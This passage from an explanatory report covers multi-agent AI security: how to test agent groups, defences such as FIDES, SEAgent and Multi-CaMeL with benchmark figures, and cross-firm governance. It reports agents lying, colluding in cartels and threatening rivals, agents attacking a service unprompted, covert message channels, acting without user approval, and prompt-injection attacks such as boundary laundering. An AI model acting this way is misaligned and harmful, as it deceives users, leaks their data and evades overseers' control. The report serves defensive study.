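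As the Foundation describes them, these tests measure ability and behaviour toward competitors, but not whether agents working for the same firm leak protected data to each other or persuade each other to drop safety rules. System cards published since August may include such tests.

In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude agents lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds, which a test of one agent might not have revealed. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training Claude for business tasks and to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it removed this training for Opus 4.8. Training meant to protect Claude from other agents may have made it treat them worse. A developer that tested only whether Claude could resist manipulation might have considered the training a success.

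Reviewing each agent's work separately has a similar limitation, because a reviewer must see all the parts of a divided task to recognise its purpose.

### Why single-agent safety still matters

Testing single agents is still useful, because a group whose members reliably refuse improper requests has fewer ways to fail. Suppose a leak requires three agents to each take an improper step, and each does so 30% of the time. If they decide independently, the leak happens 2.7% of the time. If better training reduces each agent's rate to 10%, the leak happens only 0.1% of the time, making it 27 times less likely.

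This also helps when a group has many routes to the same failure. With 20 independent chains of this kind, the chance of at least one leak falls from about 42% to 2%.

The benefit is much smaller if all three agents run on the same model and tend to fail on the same requests. If they always fail together, the chain succeeds 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. Better refusals also don't prevent failures in which no agent receives a request it should refuse, such as some cases of aggregation.

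Single-agent tests are also cheaper and make it easier to find the cause of a failure. If R gives out personnel data to anyone who asks, the firm can discover this without running H and M. It makes sense to fix such problems first, because otherwise they would dominate the results of any group test.

### A useful test of the group

*Agentic Microphysics* points out that a catalogue of group failures can't establish which interaction rules, information structures or combinations of agents are enough to cause them. To find out, a firm has to vary these while keeping the rest the same. For the example firm, a test could look like this:

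| What varies | Settings | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 3, or 30 with ten in each role | Whether larger groups fail more often |
| Channels | None; direct messages; direct messages and a shared folder | Which way of communicating makes failure possible |
| Permissions | Separate for each role, or all permissions for every agent | Whether separating permissions still protects the data |

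This gives 12 combinations. The firm should test all of them, because changing one factor at a time from the simplest setting could miss a leak that occurs only with both 30 agents and a shared folder. It should compare the results with those from each role running alone, and from one agent with all the group's permissions and the same total token budget.

The firm should measure whether a record reached H or left the firm, since a suspicious message that doesn't cause a leak matters less. It should also count how many legitimate tasks the group completed, because a group that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Some runs should include a false claim of approval or a compromised agent, and others only ordinary work, since many of the failures in earlier experiments involved no attacker.

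The firm needs about 140 runs per combination, or 1,680 for all 12, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% and a 15% failure rate. Even 140 runs without a failure can't rule out a true rate of 2%, which would mean 20 failures a day if the agents were given 1,000 tasks a day. The ICML experiments on collusion, conformity and deference had four to ten runs per condition, which is enough to discover serious failures but not to show that a group is safe.

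A test can also miss channels that its designers didn't know about, such as the software store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. A group test should therefore record everything that one agent can write and another can read, even in the condition where the agents supposedly have no channel. If agents still exchange information in that condition, the comparison is invalid, and the firm's real system may have the same unintended channel.

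## Which system designs prevent these failures, and what do they cost?

If a group test shows that the example firm's agents leak, the firm can try to stop the leak with safety instructions or implanted memories. These only change how a model is likely to respond, so an untested message may still get through. Several designs instead enforce limits in software outside the model, as ordinary permissions do. This makes them more reliable, but they also block some legitimate work.

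### Rights that travel with the request

A confused deputy can do harm because the file system checks only the agent that opens the file. Software could instead attach the requester's rights to each request and allow an action only if everyone in the delegation chain has permission for it. If agent i has the permission set Pᵢ, a chain of n agents may then do only what is in

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

When agents do whatever the others ask, each can use the permissions of all of them. If rights travel with each request, a chain of agents can do only what every agent in it is permitted to do, so adding an agent can never add a right. For example, if H asks R for a personnel file that R may read but H may not, the software refuses, however H words the request.

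However, the chain has to include the right people. In the ServiceNow test, a chain that began with the administrator would have passed every check because it left out the user who wrote the ticket.

Reid and colleagues recommend a more flexible version, in which each agent passes on only the permissions a task needs. They also recommend checking authority at every privileged action, because someone may withdraw a permission while a long task is running.

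The strict rule would defeat much of the purpose of specialised agents. H has no right to send mail outside the firm, so it could not ask M to send a customer an ordinary reply. The firm would have to give H a separate right to reply to a ticket's author through M, and define such a right for every other useful combination of agents.

Travelling rights also control actions, not the information an agent already has. If R opened a file for its own work this morning, the rule does not stop R from mentioning the contents to H this afternoon.

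### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control closes this gap by attaching restrictions to the data as labels, which carry over to any copy, summary or reply made from it. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), labels mostly record confidentiality (who may see the data) and integrity (whether it comes from a trusted source).

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. For integrity, a single untrusted source makes the whole summary untrusted.

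FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. An agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it, and may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if untrusted text did not influence the decision. With these rules alone, reading one e-mail from a stranger would block most of what an agent could do next. FIDES therefore stores the e-mail in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the model can forward the e-mail without reading it.

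If the planning model needs to know something about the contents, a second model without tools reads them and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes or no answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain a hostile instruction, so a policy can let the planning model see it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. After they removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them, averaged over the four sets of tasks.

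| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% |

FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner subject to the same checks, a result Costa and colleagues emphasise, but its completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. Some of this loss is unavoidable because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent. The rest depends on the model. OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

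The result of zero successful attacks somewhat overstates the protection a firm would get, because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. A firm would have to guess which fields an attacker will use. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the task needs, so an agent can fail the task even if it ignores the attack.

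FIDES does not stop implicit flows, in which an agent's choice of action reveals private information. If R always orders a sick-leave form after reading certain files, anyone who sees the order can infer what was in them. Costa and colleagues accepted this because blocking implicit flows would forbid almost any publicly visible action after an agent has read something private.

### SEAgent: following the path between agents

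Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, combine labels with a record of how information moves between agents. Their system, SEAgent, starts from a model with users, agents, tools and databases. Agents receive requests, tool results or retrieved text, and respond by calling tools or messaging other agents. If T_q is the smallest set of calls and messages needed for the user's request q, an agent escalates its privileges when it takes an action τ such that

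τ ∉ T_q

Because nobody knows T_q in advance, SEAgent looks for suspicious paths rather than checking this directly. During each request, it builds a graph, adding a link whenever information passes from one participant to another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of policies. If a policy matches, SEAgent blocks the call, allows it or asks the user, as that policy specifies. If no policy matches, the tool runs.

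The policies refer to attributes rather than particular tools, so a firm can add a tool without rewriting them. A language model proposes the attributes, and a person corrects them.

| Participant | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Tool | Target (local, external or physical); action (read, write or execute); sensitivity (low, moderate or high); whether its output is trusted; whether its output is personal |
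| Agent | Whether it comes from a verified source |
| Database | Whether its content is trusted; whether its content is personal |

Ji and colleagues wrote four policies for their tests, all of which block the call:

| If information comes from | It must not lead to |
|---|---|
| A tool that returns unverified external text | Writing or executing with a tool of moderate or high sensitivity |
| A highly sensitive tool that returns personal data | Sending an e-mail |
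| A database with unverified content | Using any tool above low sensitivity |
| An unverified agent | Using any tool above low sensitivity |

Any number of agents may stand between the two ends of the path, so an attacker gains nothing by adding an intermediary.

SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each request. Otherwise, a web search in one task would look connected to a request for a photo in the next. If a later task needs an earlier result, a separate model retrieves it and SEAgent restores that result's links.

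SEAgent stopped every attack on AgentDojo, where 39.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent. It also stopped every attack on an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark of hostile text, where 7% to 80% succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack. But both benchmarks test single agents. For attacks between agents, Ji and colleagues present only a case study, in which a search agent from an unverified source told a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent's fourth policy blocked the call. The case study shows that the policy works as written, but not how often it would fail against other attacks.

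Ji and colleagues measured lost utility on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks that they rewrote as single requests. SEAgent's memory was off in this test.

| Tools needed | Correct tool calls, unprotected agent | Correct tool calls, SEAgent | False alarms, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

Only two false alarms occurred, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove them, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then use it.

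With the memory switched on and the original conversations restored, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, a drop that Ji and colleagues call modest. Correctness fell from 74.4% to 50.0% on two-tool tasks but rose from 66.7% to 77.8% on tasks that needed more tools. These large, opposite changes suggest that the results are noisy.

Ji and colleagues also tested groups of five and nine agents on mortgage and travel tasks. SEAgent completed slightly more travel tasks and clearly more mortgage tasks than an unprotected group, with about a third fewer tokens. But they ran this test without the labels and policies, so it measures the memory system, not how much work the policies would block when agents cooperate.

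SEAgent also assumes that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input prompts them to. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not prompted by an attacker, and neither are most agents that share too much. A policy might still catch some of these cases, but Ji and colleagues did not design or test SEAgent for them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program containing every step of the task. A second model, which has no tools, processes the e-mails and web pages. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks policies before each tool call. A hostile e-mail therefore cannot add a step to the program, though it can still distort a summary.

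*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while performing about as well as an unprotected agent. Later tests found a larger drop in performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues gave each agent in a group its own CaMeL protection and tested the group on industrial maintenance tasks. This lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, so they could not add a step when a search turned up something unexpected.

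*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another system-level defence, DRIFT. With one of these defences in place, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 35% to 50% without a defence, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63% to 28%. *AgentDyn* (2026) used more changeable tasks and found that every defence it tested on GPT-4o sharply reduced how many tasks the model completed, often by blocking harmless actions.

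Token use also differs between designs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens an undefended agent uses. The FIDES version added 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens because it called the planning model again at every step.

A more basic problem is that agents protected individually by CaMeL can still be unsafe when combined. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an orchestrator to have a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator kept that text from its own planning model but included the resulting summary in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the request as a trusted instruction, and the agent also e-mailed the applicants' data to an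 outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents that has a tool returning untrusted data and lets agents build requests from tool results.

Their remedy, Multi-CaMeL, gives every request two parts. One contains instructions, which may not depend on any tool result, and the other contains data that the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. They compared the designs on 949 attacks per model:

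| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate for industrial tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models, which resisted nearly all of these attacks without help. These models may still need protection, because the benchmark uses only fixed attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt broke through every frontier model tested.

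Multi-CaMeL works only for hierarchies in which each agent has one superior. Its guarantee does not cover agents that message each other as peers or share a folder. It also inherits a bug from CaMeL's interpreter, which can keep treating a value as trusted after untrusted data has decided which branch of the program ran. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the use of Python and favors a simpler language built for security.

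Separating planning from reading also does not protect the values that the plan uses. In a scenario from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked a CaMeL agent to let their daughter into the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker altered the message, and the agent carried out the correct plan with the attacker's ID. A policy could forbid untrusted IDs in that step, but it would also keep the daughter out.

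### Fixed fields in place of free text

In a structured handoff, agents fill in a form that developers designed in advance. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one insurance agent passes another a policy number, an incident date, an amount and a list of documents, instead of a paragraph about the claim. Software can check each field before the message arrives. The form also helps with ordinary mistakes. If an assistant leaves the departure airport blank, the booking agent can ask for it, rather than guess as it might from a vague sentence.

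No request from another agent succeeded against Lupinacci and colleagues' narrow tool, probably because a form has little room for an argument, a false claim of approval or a hidden instruction.

Reid and colleagues caution that forms limit leaks without eliminating them. A field for "notes" brings back free text, and even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the requester chooses the question. Suppose H knows that a salary lies between 0 and 128,000 and may ask R whether it exceeds any amount. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers narrow it to

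128,000 / 2⁷ = 1,000

The form must therefore predefine the question as well as the format of the answer. This makes the system less flexible, because a request the developers did not foresee has to go to a person or fail.

### Isolation that covers storage

If two agents have no reason to communicate, the firm can remove every channel between them, including shared storage. OpenAI's agents ran on separate machines but still exchanged messages through a shared cache. Making such a store read-only helps only if an agent's requests leave no trace in it, and a cache normally keeps a copy of whatever an agent requests. Each agent may therefore need its own copy of the store, which takes more storage and slows updates.

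Isolation is hard to maintain when agents are useful to each other. *Agent-to-Agent Communications* describes a household with ten OpenClaw agents. The main agent could read the owner's private e-mail, while restricted agents talked to family members and others. One restricted agent asked the main agent for e-mail and got it. The owner switched off messages between agents but later allowed them again with more controls.

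Software now prevents the restricted agents from opening the mail, starting new agents or reading other agents' conversations. It also marks each message with its sender, and agents can't forge the mark. The owner writes that two layers of software block the original route. This seems wrong, because the main agent opened the mail in the incident. It still has access to the mail and still answers the restricted agents, so only its instructions prevent a repeat. The owner acknowledges that a restricted agent might talk the main agent into sharing private data, but considers the risk low.

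The owner's tests don't show how low it is. In all three tests that tried to get private e-mail through the main agent, the restricted agent refused to pass on the request, so the main agent never had to decide whether to allow it. Travelling rights would close the gap. The software already identifies who sent each message, so it would only have to check the sender's rights before the main agent opens the mail.

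### The example firm, repaired

The firm can now combine travelling rights with labels. It labels each personnel file as readable by R, M, the personnel staff and the employee concerned. M is on the list so that it can send employees their own letters.

| Step | Added check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H asks R to open a file | Do both H and R have the right to read it? | No, so the file stays closed |
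| R tells H something that it read earlier | May H read data with this label? | No, so the message is not delivered |
| M sends an employee a letter about their own file | May every recipient read it? | Yes, so the letter goes out |
| M sends the same letter to an outsider | May every recipient read it? | No, so the letter stays in the firm |

An override instruction can no longer release the record. Even if H convinces M that management has approved an exception, the software blocks the release because the recipient is not on the label. For a genuine exception, a person with authority has to add the recipient, so urgent letters will wait unless the firm has such a person available.

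SEAgent's four policies would fix less. If the firm marked the file-reading tool as personal and highly sensitive, they would stop M from mailing the record, but they would also stop the letter to the employee. H could still learn the record's contents through R, because H is a verified agent and no policy covers personal data passed between agents. The firm could add a policy that blocks every path from H to the file-reading tool.

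All of these repairs also stop H from finding out whether an employee is on leave, which it may need to know before it resets a password, because that information is in the personnel file. The firm has to define a safe answer. It could give R a second tool that takes an employee's name and returns only whether that person is on leave today, let H use this tool through R, and label the result as readable by H. Somebody then has to decide whether even this reveals too much, because H could ask every day for a year and build a complete record of the employee's absences, which may suggest an illness.

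Neither travelling rights nor labels stop aggregation. When H subtracts one team's salary total from another, it has permission to request both totals, and their individual and combined labels allow H to read them. To refuse the second total, the firm needs a shared record of what H has already learned. A program outside the agents could keep this record so that no agent can read the collected fragments, but the program would still need a list of dangerous combinations.

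### Which design covers which failure

The ratings below assume that the firm has set the permissions and labels correctly and that software enforces them on every known channel. "Separate planning" means Multi-CaMeL without additional policies. Researchers have tested FIDES, CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL only on benchmarks and in staged attacks, and SEAgent only on benchmarks and in a case study. Firms already use structured handoffs and isolation, but mostly without controlled tests of how many leaks they prevent.

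| Failure | Travelling rights | Labels | Separate planning | Fixed fields | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent has another open a protected file | Prevents | Prevents | No effect | Reduces | Prevents |
| An agent volunteers protected data that it already has | No effect | Prevents | No effect | Reduces | Prevents |
| An agent mails protected data to an outsider | Reduces | Prevents | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
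| Hostile text adds an action | Reduces | Prevents, if the action counts as consequential | Prevents | Reduces | Reduces |
| Hostile text changes a value in a planned action | No effect | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | No effect |
| A peer persuades an agent to drop a safety rule | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | Prevents |
| An agent combines permitted answers | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces |
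| Agents share discoveries through an unplanned channel | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents, if it covers that channel |
| Somebody divides a harmful task into harmless parts | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Main cost | Blocks useful delegation | Blocks work that mixes trusted and untrusted data | Agents can't add steps to a plan | Unforeseen requests fail | Agents can't help each other |

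## Who can act when the agents belong to different organisations?

The example firm could repair its system because it owned all three agents. It could take a permission away from H, label R's files and stop M from sending a letter. If H instead asks a payroll supplier's agent about an employee, the firm can't change what that agent may read or whom it will answer. The firm can only limit what H may ask and what data it gives the supplier.

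In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, commented on a small case of this kind. A customer's AI assistant had booked gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The case involved only one agent but affected three parties. The gym could tighten its booking system but had no control over the assistant, and the customer who lost a place had no control over either.

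### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate or agree to when they join a marketplace, for example. A contract binds the organisations, and shared infrastructure, such as a common message format, controls what passes between their agents. In an open environment, agents meet without a common authority, and any shared standards are voluntary.

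A firm's tier depends on where its agents operate, not on how capable they are, and it can change without anyone at the firm deciding that it should. A service agent built for human customers leaves the first tier as soon as a customer uses an agent to contact it. An agent can also leave a governed environment partway through a task. In a demonstration that Reid and colleagues cite, the security company Zenity Labs got an OpenClaw agent to open a new channel to a bot controlled by an attacker.

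| Failure | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment | What nobody can yet do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect data access | The firm can change permissions and check every request | Each firm can limit what it sends, and the contract can restrict what the recipient does with it | Each firm can only limit what its own agents can read and send | Take back data that another organisation has received |
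| Override instructions | The firm can filter messages and stop any agent | Each firm can protect its own agents, and the operator of a shared channel can trace and block messages | Each firm can treat outside messages as untrusted | Halt an instruction that spreads across many platforms |
| Coordinated capability | The firm can test and monitor the whole group | The operator can monitor all participants and pause their activity | Each firm can cap what its own agents do and spend | Reliably notice when agents with many different owners together become dangerous |

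Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is an example of the open tier. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents there. The count doesn't show how many succeeded. A firm whose agents read the site could not remove the posts. For a time, it also could not rely on a post it had already checked, because the site let people edit existing posts without logging in.

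Coordinated capability is hard to control because each company may see only part of it. If somebody divides a harmful task between Claude and Llama, as Jones and colleagues did, Anthropic sees only the requests to Claude, while Llama can run on the user's own computers. In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face could shut the agents out but could not switch them off. OpenAI could have done so, but it did not yet know that the agents were its own.

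### One purchase, two firms

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company sends a purchasing agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Negotiations with a seller's agent take several days. Meanwhile, the company realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in its permission system. The purchasing agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000, say $18,000.

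The seller first has to know who it is dealing with. If the purchasing agent uses a secret key, this proves only that the sender has access to the key. If several of the buyer's agents share the key, the seller can't tell which of them made the offer, and if somebody stole the key, the offer may not come from the buyer.

Even knowing for certain who the agent is would not establish what it is authorised to do. The offer was within the limit when negotiations began and $8,000 above it when they ended. The seller can't see the buyer's permission system, so it can't tell that the offer has gone over the limit.

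The two firms can then dispute who is responsible. The buyer can argue that its agent had no authority to make the deal. The seller can answer that nobody told it this, and that it has already set aside stock or hired a carrier. Both firms' logs may be accurate, since one records a lower limit and the other an agreed sale. In this case the buyer seems mainly at fault, because only the buyer could have made its agent check again. Fault would be harder to assign if a third firm's agent had passed on the limit, or if the seller's agent had pressed for a quick decision.

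Several measures would help. The purchasing agent could check its limit again just before it commits, both agents could confirm the terms in writing, and the marketplace could allow a cooling-off period. A form with fixed fields does not always prevent misunderstandings. Reid and colleagues imagine a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. The form is complete and correctly filled in, but the firms never agreed on what its fields mean.

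A cooling-off period also protects money better than data. The buyer may be able to return the servers, but the example firm can't undo the disclosure of a personnel record to a supplier.

### What an agent would have to prove

The seller needs five kinds of evidence to rely on the purchasing agent. The last column gives the situation in August 2026, as Reid and colleagues describe it.

| What the seller needs to know | What could prove it | Status |
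|---|---|---|
| Which agent sent the offer | A separate key for each running agent | The technology exists, but many agents have no identity that others can verify |
| Who is answerable for the agent | A credential from somebody who has checked the owner | Standards exist, but no widely trusted issuer does |
| What the owner allowed | A signed permission that names the task and the limit | Possible within one system, but no institution is clearly responsible for connecting different vendors' identity systems |
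| Whether the permission still holds | A check with the issuer, or a credential that expires quickly | Without a central issuer, nobody can reliably tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid |
| What the agents did | Records that each firm signs and neither can secretly alter | Possible if the firms agree to share them |

If the purchasing agent delegates part of the work, the delegated request has to include the buyer's permission. Otherwise the seller knows who owns the last agent in the chain but not whether the original buyer agreed to the request.

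The main gap is institutional. Two technical standards are mature: decentralised identifiers, which give an agent an identity without a central register, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that others can check. But a credential is of little use if the recipient doesn't trust its issuer. Reid and colleagues compare agents' situation to that of websites before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to verify a site. Agents have no equivalent service. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but they have little reason to issue them to an agent that someone runs at home.

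Short-lived credentials partly solve the problem of withdrawn permissions. If the purchasing agent's credential had expired every hour, the agent would have needed a new one within an hour of the buyer lowering the limit, and the new one could have had the $10,000 limit. A credential valid for a week might still have had the $20,000 limit when the agent closed the deal. But frequent renewal is awkward for long-running agents, and an agent that can't reach the issuer has to stop.

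Card payments are further ahead. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026 and lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things. The merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. This probably works because card networks already have contracts with banks and merchants, so it is better evidence for federated governance than for identity in open environments.

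A verified identity would make false reputations harder to build, though it would not show that an agent is honest or that nobody has manipulated it. On Moltbook, security researchers could trace only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 agents per owner. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, but if a reputation system treats each agent as an independent reviewer, an owner with 88 agents can give one of them 87 favourable reviews. According to Reid and colleagues, no reputation system in use could reliably prevent this.

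### Which official texts are binding?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the closest link to binding law. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, but it helps them show they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, call the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interacting agents. Both work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which campaigns for more attention to these risks. They welcome the Code but consider it only part of what is needed, and expected European standards to replace it by 2027.

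The Code applies to companies that provide general-purpose models. It may lead them to examine how their models behave among other agents, but it does not specify what a buyer's agent must prove to a seller's agent. Most firms that only use agents have binding duties from other sources. Data-protection law applies whether an employee or an agent sends out a personnel record, and a marketplace's rules bind the firms that accept them, even if no law required those rules.

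The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains advice only. The directorate wrote it with security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend that developers:

- give each agent its own cryptographic identity and have agents authenticate every call to one another
- keep a trusted registry and refuse any agent that is not on it
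- forbid agents to delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it
- log all interactions between agents in one place.

A single firm can do all of this, but two firms would first have to agree on who keeps the registry and who may read the log.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep R away from personnel files. Many firms will probably ignore this advice, since some of the most useful work for agents involves sensitive data. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes a more flexible recommendation to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and security practices mature.

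The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* gives Australian firms similar advice for open environments. A firm whose agent connects to anonymous people or their agents should assume that somebody may attack or manipulate the agent, and should limit what the agent can access inside the firm.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, imposes no duties either. According to Reid and colleagues, its second edition discusses agents at much greater length than the first. It concludes that agent failures carry distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that interactions between agents add further risks.

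### Are existing rules enough?

Some hold that firms mainly need to apply the security and liability rules they already have. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come close to this view on security. They regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to manage them within established cyber security frameworks. Limited permissions and proper identity checks would have prevented several failures described earlier, including the ServiceNow leak. But the agencies also call the relevant standards immature and warn that controls designed for people do not always suit agents.

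Liability law can also help. Courts have long dealt with employees who exceed their authority, and can often hold an employer to a deal if the other side reasonably believed the employee was allowed to make it. A court could treat the $18,000 purchase similarly. If firms have to pay for what their agents agree to, they have a strong reason to make those agents check their limits. It is less clear how such rules apply when agents from many firms each contribute a reasonable step and no single step caused the harm.

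Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz argue for shared infrastructure, including unique identifiers for AI systems, registries and central incident reporting. They compare agents to ships, which broadcast their position and identity so that others can avoid them. The comparison supports their point that agents with many different owners need common rules. But ships are expensive, few and visible even when they stop broadcasting, while almost anyone can start an agent and copy it within seconds.

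Identifiers would therefore help most with agents whose owners want to cooperate. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used human users' credentials, so a voluntary identifier would probably not have revealed them. A service could refuse every visitor that can't prove its identity, but this would also shut out people with good reasons to remain anonymous. Better isolation at OpenAI would have been a more direct remedy, and OpenAI could have provided it without anyone else's agreement.

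Aggregation is a better argument for shared infrastructure, because H could still combine the permitted answers from two suppliers even if each improved its security. To stop this, the suppliers would have to compare what they have told H, which their contracts might forbid.

No one knows how often such things happen. Reid and colleagues note that many of today's commercial agents still deal with people, as when Walmart's agents negotiate with suppliers' human negotiators. Firms also have little reason to publish failures they discover internally, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that existing rules are working. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they warn that identity systems and emergency stops will be much harder to add once large numbers of agents depend on arrangements that lack them. But governments could also require a standard too early,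 before anyone knows how agents from different firms will work together, and firms would then have to build around its mistakes. Incident reporting carries less of this risk because it does not require firms to agree in advance on how their agents should communicate.
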